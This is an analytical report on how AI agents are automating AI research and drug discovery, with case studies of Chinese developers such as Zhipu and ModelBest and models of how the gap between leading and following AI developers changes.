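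The value of old software depends partly on what it would cost to replace. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForgeTrain* that general frameworks made sense when code was expensive, but run more slowly than a program written for one model on one kind of chip. Megatron-LM, one such framework, has to suit every model its users might train. For example, two of its methods for sending data while the chips calculate need different values of the same setting, so a model that could benefit from both can use only one. Now that AI agents write code cheaply, a developer can afford a separate framework for each model.

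This should help makers of rival chips, whose customers need software for only the few models they use. But AI models have probably learned from far more public code for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, so agents may be better at programming Nvidia's.

### Zhipu's serving system

On 17 September 2026, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), described how the company had prepared its GLM-5.3-Flash model to serve users on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. An agent based on another Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, had worked on the system. Two weeks after GLM-5.3-Flash first ran on these chips, they were carrying all its production traffic. Over that time, throughput (the amount of work the system handles in a given time) rose 3.2 times.

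The 3.2-fold gain is relative to the first version of the system that ran on the same chips. It is not a comparison of Chinese chips with Nvidia's, or of the agent with human engineers. The first version of a program on unfamiliar hardware is usually slow, so some of the gain would probably have come anyway. Zhipu also says the finished system used its hardware about as efficiently as mainstream Nvidia chips are used. If so, the first version was only about a third as efficient (1/3.2), which gives a rough idea of how much immature software can reduce efficiency.

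Reports disagree about how much the agent did. 东方财富网's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) credits the agent with designing, debugging and optimising the system. According to APPSO, Tang said it helped find bottlenecks, suggested improvements and made some of the code changes, alongside the company's engineers. APPSO's more modest account is easier to believe because it follows Tang's own description.

The agent fixed problems with both accuracy and speed. When the system split a very long text among several chips, small rounding errors built up as the chips combined their results. The agent found where the errors arose by comparing different ways of running the calculation, and the public software project involved accepted its fix. It also found that some data transfers were adding more than 30% to the running time in certain cases, and traced the delay through code in two programming languages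 to a lock that the code released too late.

Zhipu's engineers had made such work easier by giving the agent tools to check each calculation, see where time was going and run quick experiments. They call this "dense feedback". Without it, an agent that sees throughput fall by 20% does not know which part of the system is at fault. OpenAI's agents mostly failed at complex coding tasks for inference, so Zhipu's agent may have succeeded because of these tools, or because people did the hardest parts.

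The system worked at scale. Before releasing the model, Zhipu offered it anonymously on two platforms for developers, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Chinese chips handled all of that traffic, according to the company's statement in 东方财富网's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026). The model was also priced at about a fortieth of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) reports that the developers attribute the low price mainly to the model's design, so it is not good evidence of what the agent achieved.

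### ModelBest's training framework

ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes small models called MiniCPM, used AI for an earlier stage of the work, writing the training framework. In September 2026 it announced that AI had written one from scratch that matched Megatron-LM in 8 hours and overtook it within 2.5 days. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an overview of Chinese work on self-improving AI, adds that the same work would have taken three to five top engineers at least six months.

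In the paper by He and colleagues, who include ModelBest staff, the agent starts with an empty code repository and an existing framework to imitate. Its program must first reproduce the framework's calculations bit for bit, which makes mistakes easy to locate because any difference must be an error. Once the two match, the agent may reorder calculations or combine steps to gain speed, as long as the model still learns equally well. A test program that the agent cannot edit runs real training after each change and keeps only the improvements. No person takes part once the process has begun.

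They measured speed as the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that went into useful calculation. The table shows five of their seven tests. The number in each model's name is its parameter count, in billions (B) or millions (M).

| Model | Chip | Existing framework | AI-written framework | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4 0.5B | Nvidia H100 | 43.9% (Megatron-LM) | 46.1% | 4.9% |
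| MiniCPM5 1B | Nvidia H100 | 48.5% (Megatron-LM) | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM5 16B | Nvidia H100 | 23.5% (Megatron-LM) | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| MiniCPM5 1B | Huawei Ascend 910 | 40.2% (MindSpeed) | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5 130M | Huawei Ascend 910 | 23.0% (PyTorch) | 30.6% | 33.2% |

The well-known figures of 8 hours and 2.5 days seem to come from a separate run with the 0.5B model on 16 Nvidia chips. In the paper, the new framework first passed Megatron-LM after roughly ten hours and reached its final speed two to three days later. It was then about 3% faster, running at 41.7% of the chips' maximum speed compared with 40.3% for Megatron-LM. Further work on individual kernels raised the new framework's figure to 44.1%.

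The speed of the run is impressive, but the comparison with months of human work is less so, because ModelBest started the wider project in May and people spent time building the tests and instructions before the ten hours began. The resulting code also works for one small model, while Megatron-LM works for many large ones. He and his colleagues say they have not yet shown that the method works for larger models or that anyone can maintain the code over the long term.

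The tests on Huawei's chips are more relevant to the value of Nvidia's software. The 1B model ran in similar tests on both kinds of chip. With the existing frameworks, Huawei's chips reached 83% of the efficiency of Nvidia's (40.2/48.5). With AI-written frameworks on both, the figure rose to 91% (46.4/50.8). Automated coding removed about half of the difference, even though Nvidia's chips benefited too. Efficiency here is relative to each chip's own maximum, so a slower chip is still slower at equal efficiency. The comparison also covers only one small model, and the 16B result shows that Nvidia's software can also leave a lot of room for improvement.

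The agent also needed the old software. It copied Megatron-LM before improving on it, and Huawei's MindSpeed builds on Megatron-LM's core. He et al. also gave the agent a record of which optimisations had paid off in the past, because many of them make a program slower before they make it faster. In one test without the rules about training quality, the agent stuck to exact copying and never got beyond about 37%, compared with 46% under the full system. Old experience helped a great deal here, whereas the model of Brezis et al. requires it to be of little use with the new method.

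### Test environments at DeepSeek and Moonshot

Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks in sandboxes, isolated computer environments where mistakes do no harm. Engineers used to set these up by hand. 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek and Tsinghua University announced a system in September 2026 that produces about 3 million sandboxes a day on 30,000 processor cores. Agents now build the environments used to train better agents, which can in turn build better environments.

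Zhipu has automated this step as well. SiliconANGLE reports that the company used specialised agents to create sandboxes modelled on real software projects and to write programming exercises for them. A separate agent checked that the exercises could be solved before GLM-5.3 attempted them.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and testing Kimi K3. The usual isolation method kept crashing under this load, so its engineers switched to Firecracker, an open-source system from Amazon. Moonshot also uses an agent to monitor training runs. When something goes wrong, the agent chooses the best match from 26 recorded responses to earlier problems and returns the run to a safe point.

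These figures show how much of the work the companies have automated, but not how much better or cheaper their models became as a result.

### The five-level scale

In September 2026, 35 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organisations published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It grades AI systems from 1 to 5 by how far they can improve themselves. At the lower levels, people still lead most of the development (Live Science, *Could AI ever build itself?*). According to 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), systems around levels 2 and 3 look for their own ways to improve and decide what experience to gather. Systems at higher levels take over more of the process, and those at level 5 can change the mechanism of improvement itself.

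An agent that rewrites a whole training framework from a general request might rate 4 for that task on Epoch AI's scale, but it has hardly improved itself if it is no better at such work afterwards.

雷峰网 reports that the paper places most systems at the world's leading companies between levels 1 and 2. Some early examples reach levels 3 and 4 in areas such as software engineering, and level 5 exists only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes. 虎嗅网 puts most current systems at levels 2 to 3. Either way, the scale is too coarse to show whether Chinese companies are ahead of American ones. ModelBest contributed to the paper, so it helped write the scale that others now use to judge it.

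雷峰网 found in October that Chinese developers were using AI to improve training procedures, serving systems, kernels and the software around agents, but that none had yet used it to rewrite a model's weights (its trained parameters). Tang likewise described Zhipu's work as an early form that was still far from true self-improvement. Zhipu nevertheless plans for GLM-6.0 to be "fully self-trained".

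### Can AI propose new methods?

Making existing software faster is easier to automate than inventing a better way for models to learn. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent such methods, using 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent receives working code, including the best human methods the researchers could reproduce, and may change only one component, such as the rule that updates a model during training. The new method has to work in at least three settings. The test also limits the size of the agent's model, because a bigger model can score higher without a better method.

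On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average only 42.6 overall, because different methods do best on different measures. The table shows the average for each agent's first attempt and for the version it submitted after running up to three tests.

| Model | First attempt | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
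| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Claude beat the best human methods in two areas, robotics and optimisation, but no model did so overall. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown. Weaker models did better when the researchers asked them to tune an existing method instead of inventing one. In another experiment, agents could decide how to divide a computing budget between small and large trials. Only GPT-5.4 improved, which suggests that the others were poor at choosing informative experiments.

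These results are from May 2026, and all five models are now out of date. The test also allowed at most 20 actions per task and little time to think. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) reported in August that newer models were scoring higher on a 30-task version, though the leading scores were still low. Since then AI has proved major mathematical theorems, so its ability to find new methods may also have improved a good deal.

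*ZGCM-1* reports the same difference in its developers' own work, rating AI at level 4 of 5 for running experiments and for deployment, but only level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms. Zhipu's and ModelBest's successes were both in engineering, where a test can quickly show whether a change helped, so they are weak evidence that a latecomer can automate the parts of research that depend more on judgement.

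### Did they adopt early, catch up or overtake?

The public record suggests that leading American developers adopted automated research first. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system was improving data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. According to 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped monitor and debug the model's own training. Zhipu's report came seven months after OpenAI's, and 东方财富网 described it as the first by a Chinese developer about a system in production. As late as June, Chow wrote in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) that Chinese companies were beginning to raise the subject.

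Chinese companies had good reason to announce quickly that they had automated their research. Zhipu's shares rose 8.3% on the day of its report, and 雷峰网 says that a start-up can raise its valuation by at least a fifth by mentioning "self-training" to investors. So it is unlikely that many Chinese companies automated their research long before announcing it.

Chinese developers may still have been first at particular tasks. He and colleagues believe theirs is the first complete training framework written by AI to match one written by people, though a leading American laboratory could have done the same privately. It is harder to say who has automated more of their research overall. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that people were closely involved in most changes and only 11.9% needed very little human interaction. No comparable figures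 exist for Zhipu or DeepSeek, and even if their share of AI-written code were similar, the rest of the work could differ greatly.

The evidence for catching up is better, at least in chip software. Zhipu says it came close to Nvidia's efficiency in two weeks, and ModelBest's tests suggest that AI-written code can remove a good part of the difference. But Chinese chips are still slower, and Chinese developers have fewer chips than the largest American companies. How far Chinese models trail American ones also depends on much more than chip software.

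Chinese developers release models sooner after training, which might help them catch up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that American companies often take months to release a model, while Chinese ones use that time to keep improving theirs. If automated research needs data from users, faster releases could give Chinese developers an advantage. But the same article says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally, and those may be more useful for research than data from users.

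Chinese developers have pulled ahead only in small parts of the software. A ModelBest kernel for the attention backward pass, a step in training, was faster than all the established versions that He and colleagues tested on Nvidia's H100. ModelBest's kernel for the forward pass was slower than Nvidia's. In October another ModelBest system came first in kernel rankings run by Huawei and by Nvidia, according to 雷峰网. These leads may not last, because other developers can also use agents to write kernels. A faster kernel for an Nvidia chip also makes that chip more attractive to buy.

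### Lack of legacy, scarcity or imitation

A lack of legacy software explains some of what these companies did. Zhipu had no mature software for its 100,000 chips, so it gave up little by letting an agent rewrite what there was. But *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the training system for Zhipu's GLM-5 model, released in February 2026, extended software from an earlier generation. ModelBest ran five of its seven tests on Nvidia's chips, which already had good software, and still had the agent write a new framework. Existing software therefore did not prevent automation, and in ModelBest's case it provided the standard that the agent had to meet.

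Scarcity better explains what Chinese developers chose to automate. A company that cannot buy more good chips has to get more work out of the ones it has, so it gains a lot from better kernels and serving systems. It may also be short of engineers who know the new chips well, as Japanese cotton mills were short of mule spinners. But American companies have automated the same kind of work without being cut off from Nvidia. Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve kernels, and Meta has a system that writes them for several kinds of chip. Both companies spend so much on computing that even a small gain in efficiency is worth a lot. Scarcity probably made automation more urgent for Chinese developers, but they would have had reason to automate this work without it.

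Imitation and borrowing seem to explain the most. Chinese developers began to report automated research after American leaders had shown it could work, and they used tools others had made. ModelBest copied the behaviour of Nvidia's framework and used Anthropic's Claude models to write most of the code. This resembles Gerschenkron's account of a latecomer drawing on a backlog of existing technology, except that the borrowed technology can now do some of the research.

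A latecomer that borrows a leader's model can also lose access to it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so ModelBest could not count on having the next version. But ModelBest had already used a Chinese alternative, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which wrote the framework for the 130M model's full training run on Huawei's chips. The finished model scored about one point higher on average than one trained with PyTorch. Although the model is very small, the result shows that a Chinese developer can automate this kind of work without an American model or American chips.

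## Drug discovery: AI-first companies and established firms

A drug maker may wait years to learn whether a medicine works, while a Chinese AI developer can often find out within minutes whether a change has made its software faster. Companies founded around AI now compete with established drug makers that have decades of experimental records and long experience with hospitals and regulators. The AI-first companies adopted automated research sooner than most of these firms but have not yet matched them in getting medicines approved.

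### From a biological target to a medicine

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent, reasonably safe and easy for the body to absorb. After tests in cells and animals, the company picks one compound as its preclinical candidate. More safety tests follow before a regulator allows trials in people.

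AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the trial phases using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% move on. Phase III tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25–30% move on. On these figures, about 6% of the drugs that enter phase I pass all three phases.

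AI contributes most before clinical trials, when it can rank targets, propose molecules and predict how they will behave in the body. Robots can do some of the laboratory work. Recursion, an American AI-first company, uses them to treat cells with different compounds and photograph the results, running up to about two million experiments a week. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

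Established drug makers have used robots since the 1990s to screen large collections of compounds. Letting AI choose the next experiment is newer. AI can also help plan a trial, but patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works.

### Rentosertib, from computer to patients

The best-documented example is rentosertib, a drug from the AI-first company Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal disease that scars the lungs.

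In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how Insilico found the drug's target. An AI system ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block. The system ranked TNIK first. Cancer researchers already knew of TNIK, but nobody had tried it as a target for this disease.

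A second system generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK that the researchers had selected. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early compounds bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team did further rounds of design. The team had a candidate about 18 months after finding the target.

The table combines these results with the phase III plan in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

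| Step | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Target identified | end of 2019 | – |
| Main phase I trial | from 2022 | 78 healthy volunteers |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 71 patients |
| First patient in phase III | September 2026 | 320 patients planned |
| First phase III results | December 2029 (expected) | – |
| Approval | September 2030 (at best) | – |

The phase IIa trial measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico's researchers, reports that the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml over 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from these intervals gives it a confidence interval that just includes zero. The result is promising, but 18 patients are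 too few to settle whether the drug works.

Insilico then skipped phase IIb and went to phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even so, two years passed between the end of one trial and the first patient in the next. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" once a company has a candidate.

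### How fast and how successful are AI-first companies?

Insilico Medicine (2026) says it reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the out-of-pocket cost of finding rentosertib at about $150,000, but warns that companies report such figures themselves. That sum presumably excludes what Insilico spent building its AI systems.

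An average time to a candidate also leaves out the projects that never produced one. Suppose a company starts ten projects, of which five yield a candidate after 12 months and five are abandoned after 24. It can truthfully report an average of 12 months, but it has spent 180 months of project time on five candidates, or 36 months for each. Companies also decide when to start counting, and they may choose easier targets. Some of the speed is probably real, because Insilico has named 31 candidates, which is a lot for a company of its size. Regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials by July 2026.

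Trial results are harder to cherry-pick, though the numbers are small. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI (88%) had passed phase I by the end of 2023. *Redefining drug discovery* compares this with a historical rate of 40–65%. The advantage looks smaller beside the FDA's figure of 70%. In phase II, four of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests a reason for the difference. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI may be no better than people at predicting that. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are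 less likely anyway. If so, even the phase I result is weak evidence of AI's contribution. Ten drugs are also too few to rule out a large improvement or deterioration in phase II.

Several AI-first companies have had drugs fail. Exscientia's DSP-1181 did not advance past phase I. Recursion's REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, showed limited benefit, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that this contributed to cuts in the company's other projects. BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed. Most conventional drugs fail too, but each failure does more harm to a company with only a few drugs in trials. Recursion and Exscientia merged in 2024.

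No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. According to AIAIAI.FYI, there is a dispute over whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

### What established drug makers already have

Takeda, a Japanese company founded in 1781, bought zasocitinib from Nimbus in 2023 for $4 billion upfront and ran the phase III trials. The drug closest to becoming the first AI-discovered medicine therefore depended on an established company's money and experience to get that far.

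Trial networks can save more time than AI does. Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug maker, tested nerandomilast on 1,177 patients with the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. It ran the trial at more than 300 hospitals and clinics and had its main results about two years after the first patient joined. The FDA approved the drug in October 2025. Insilico expects to take more than three years to get results for rentosertib from 320 patients at about 50 sites. Bristol Myers Squibb tested another rival, admilparant, in a phase II trial in which 255 patients with the disease took it for 26 weeks, according to MIMS's *Admilparant shows promise in idiopathic, progressive pulmonary fibrosis* (2025).

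Boehringer already sold nintedanib, one of the two main drugs for the disease, so nerandomilast could take sales from the company's existing product. The replacement effect should have made Boehringer cautious about developing nerandomilast. But drug patents expire, so a drug maker knows roughly when its income from a medicine will fall and has to prepare a successor. This probably makes the effect weaker than in industries where a product can sell for decades.

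Old experimental records have become more valuable too. Scientific papers mostly describe compounds that worked, but a drug maker's archive also contains thousands that did not. An AI model needs examples of both to predict which molecules will fail. In September 2025 the American drug maker Eli Lilly began offering small biotechnology companies access to AI models trained on data that had cost it more than $1 billion to produce. In return, these companies contribute data from their own experiments, so Lilly's existing data helps it gather more.

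Money is becoming less of an obstacle for a few newcomers. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion. But Merck, an established American firm, spent about $18 billion on research and development in 2024 alone and can pay for it from sales.

Established firms can also adopt AI without building it. BioNTech bought the AI company InstaDeep in 2023, and Lilly and Novartis hired Isomorphic in 2024 to design molecules for targets they chose. Partnerships like Isomorphic's usually involve a modest upfront payment and much larger ones if a drug succeeds. The drug maker can see which methods work before committing, like the company in Tewari's model that runs a pilot first. It still needs enough absorptive capacity to judge what it is buying, and it may pay a high price for a drug it could have found itself.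 AI-first companies gain income and access to trials from these deals, but give up part of the profit and often control of the drug.

### China's rise in biotechnology

China has come much closer to the leading countries in drug development than AI-first firms have to the leading drug companies. Bloomberg counted more than 1,250 new drugs that entered development in China in 2024, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. In 2015 China had about 160, less than 6% of the world total. According to DealForma, which tracks licensing deals, Chinese companies supplied about 30% of the drugs that large drug makers licensed for at least $50 million upfront in 2024, up from none five years earlier.

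AI can explain little of this, because most of these drugs came from projects that began before generative AI was of much use in drug discovery. China began reforming its drug regulation in 2015, and from 2018 a company could start a trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. Many scientists returned from abroad, and laboratory work was cheap. Chinese companies often took a target that others had already identified and quickly made a better drug for it. They were catching up by borrowing, as Gerschenkron described, and their well-trained chemists gave them the absorptive capacity to do so.

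Insilico's trials of rentosertib give a rough way to separate the effect of AI from that of the country, because the drug and the AI behind it were the same in China and the United States. Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology news site, that Insilico chose China for its phase IIa trial because the country has many patients and enrolment there is very efficient. All 71 patients joined within nine months. A similar trial in the United States was still enrolling patients when the Chinese results appeared in 2025. The comparison suggests that conditions in China saved time that AI could not, although the American trial may have started later.

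AI could contribute more from now on. Chinese companies can use it to find new targets and to improve drugs for known ones, then test the drugs in fast, inexpensive trials. TMTPost's *AI制药2026*, a Chinese overview, calls computing power, models, data, laboratories and clinical evidence all indispensable. China's recent strength is mostly in laboratories and clinical evidence, which are also the hardest of these to obtain online.

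### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents a model for estimating how much AI can speed up a field. In this model, progress depends on many research tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, including microscopes as well as AI, can do some. The effect of better machines depends on the share of tasks they do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

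The strength of these bottlenecks depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one output without limit. If progress is the ordinary average of the two outputs, it also rises without limit, but if it is the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, it can never exceed 2. Jones cites earlier estimates that progress in the typical scientific field is close to the harmonic mean. Those estimates come from differences between people on research teams, so they may not apply exactly to machines.

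If machines account for a share *s* of research spending and become λ times as productive, progress under the harmonic mean becomes

1 / (1 − *s*(1 − 1/√λ))²

times faster. Jones takes *s* to be about one third. Machines that are 100 times as productive then make progress about 2.04 times as fast, and infinitely productive ones only 2.25 times. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because the rest needs equipment such as centrifuges, the limit is 1.44.

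Automating more of people's tasks makes a much larger difference. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the tasks that people do now would make progress 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development.

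Even the modest figures may overstate how much faster a new drug can be developed. Half of the effect in the 2.25 figure comes from money: machines that cost almost nothing free a third of the budget, which then pays for more of everything else. But extra money cannot shorten a 52-week trial. Amdahl's law is therefore a better guide to the time from target to approval.

For example, if everything goes as planned, rentosertib will be approved about 10.75 years after Insilico found the drug's target. Finding a candidate took 1.5 of those years, and the later steps take the other 9.25. The table compares this with a company that needs four years to find a candidate, and with companies whose trial networks shorten the later steps by a third.

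| | Years to a candidate | Years afterwards | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, slow trials | 4 | 9.25 | 13.25 | 1 |
| AI, slow trials | 1.5 | 9.25 | 10.75 | 1.2 |
| Instant discovery, slow trials | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 | 1.4 |
| No AI, faster trials | 4 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| AI, faster trials | 1.5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

The company with faster trials and no AI finishes about half a year before the AI-first one. If that company later adopts AI, perhaps by buying it, it saves another 2.5 years on each new drug. Adopting AI first doesn't remove the slow steps, which take no longer for a company that adopts it late.

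AI can also be used to produce more drug candidates rather than to produce them faster. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, argues that the extra candidates will queue for phase II trials, and cites a similar warning from the biotechnology investor Bruce Booth. The queue would matter less if AI chose better targets. Raising the phase II pass rate from 33% to 66% would double the number of medicines from the same number of phase II trials, if the phase III pass rate stayed the same. But companies learn which targets were right only from trials in patients, and established drug makers run most of the large trials.

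## Whether automated research widens or narrows the gap

AI development has fewer slow steps than drug development, so automated research could quickly change the gap between leader and follower. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how much each of them speeds up and how much of the leader's progress the follower can copy.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a leader advances by 1 unit of capability a month. A follower advances by 0.7 units through its own work, and spillovers close another 10% of the gap each month. While the gap is small, there is little to copy and the follower falls further behind. Once the gap reaches 3 units, spillovers add 0.3 units a month, so the follower also advances by 1 and the gap stops growing. The leader covers 3 units in 3 months, so the follower stays 3 months behind.

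If the leader's speed is *L*, the follower's own speed is *F* and spillovers close a share *d* of the gap each month, the gap settles at (*L* − *F*)/*d* units. Dividing that by *L* gives the time lag. The table shows how automation might change these values, and all the figures are illustrative.

| | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Gap closed by spillovers each month | Capability gap | Time lag |
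|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 0.7 | 10% | 3 units | 3 months |
| Leader speeds up more | 2 | 1.2 | 10% | 8 units | 4 months |
| Both double | 2 | 1.4 | 10% | 6 units | 3 months |
| Both double, leader more secretive | 2 | 1.4 | 5% | 12 units | 6 months |
| Both double, copying gets easier | 2 | 1.4 | 20% | 3 units | 1.5 months |

When both speeds double, the follower is still 3 months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time, so the capability gap grows even though the time lag stays the same. To keep the gap at 3 units without getting better at copying, the follower would have to raise its own speed from 0.7 to 1.7, about 2.4 times, while the leader's speed only doubles. The gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its new level, so measurements made soon after a change would miss much of its effect.

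*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model of the same kind, with figures based on a scenario, not on measurements. The follower starts six months behind, and spillovers close about 10.6% of the gap each month. AI research accelerates as AI improves, and the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A six-month lag equals about 6% of the distance between those two levels of AI at the start of that period, and more than half of it by the end.

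### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give the best public evidence of the gap, because anyone can test them and most of the strongest come from Chinese followers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

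Such figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Earlier releases show no clear trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

Estimates of the lag also depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months for 2023 to October 2025. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag was six months. The average capability gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

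In cybersecurity the lag is longer, at six to seven months by Epoch's estimate (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between the leading closed models of March and April, while the best closed models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

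The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long planning.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Date | Time lag |
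|---|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | Best available each day | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Cybersecurity index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity tests, AISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

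AISI's later results show that followers can gain much more capable models even while their lag stays steady. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July. But closed models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability that spring, and by November an open-weight model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a leading closed model from June.

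The true gap is probably wider than most of these figures. Developers can tune models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The figures also exclude leading companies' unreleased models, which matter most for automated research. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, each month of lag now represents about twice as much progress.

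In a small test that bears more directly on research, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing a study and writing a short research article. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the leading closed models did well on coding and data analysis. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. A latecomer relying on open-weight models may therefore be further behind in automating research than the models' benchmark scores suggest.

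### How the leader's progress reaches followers

The easiest way to benefit from someone else's AI research is to download a model. Followers have their own reasons to keep publishing model weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own chips. Leaders cannot prevent people from downloading followers' models by keeping their own secret, and automation makes those downloads more valuable because the models can do some of the research. But a company that publishes its weights because it is behind might stop if it took the lead.

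Published methods help followers more when AI agents can repeat the experiments, but leading American companies publish little about how they train their models. Even when a method is secret, rivals can learn from its success what is worth trying. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail, but DeepSeek matched it 130 days later and published its own method.

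Researchers who change jobs take their judgement with them, as Korean engineers did when they left American chip companies for Samsung. Automation may weaken this transfer of knowledge. If agents run most of the experiments, fewer people learn first-hand from running them, and more of the company's knowledge is in code, logs and model weights that a departing employee cannot legally take.

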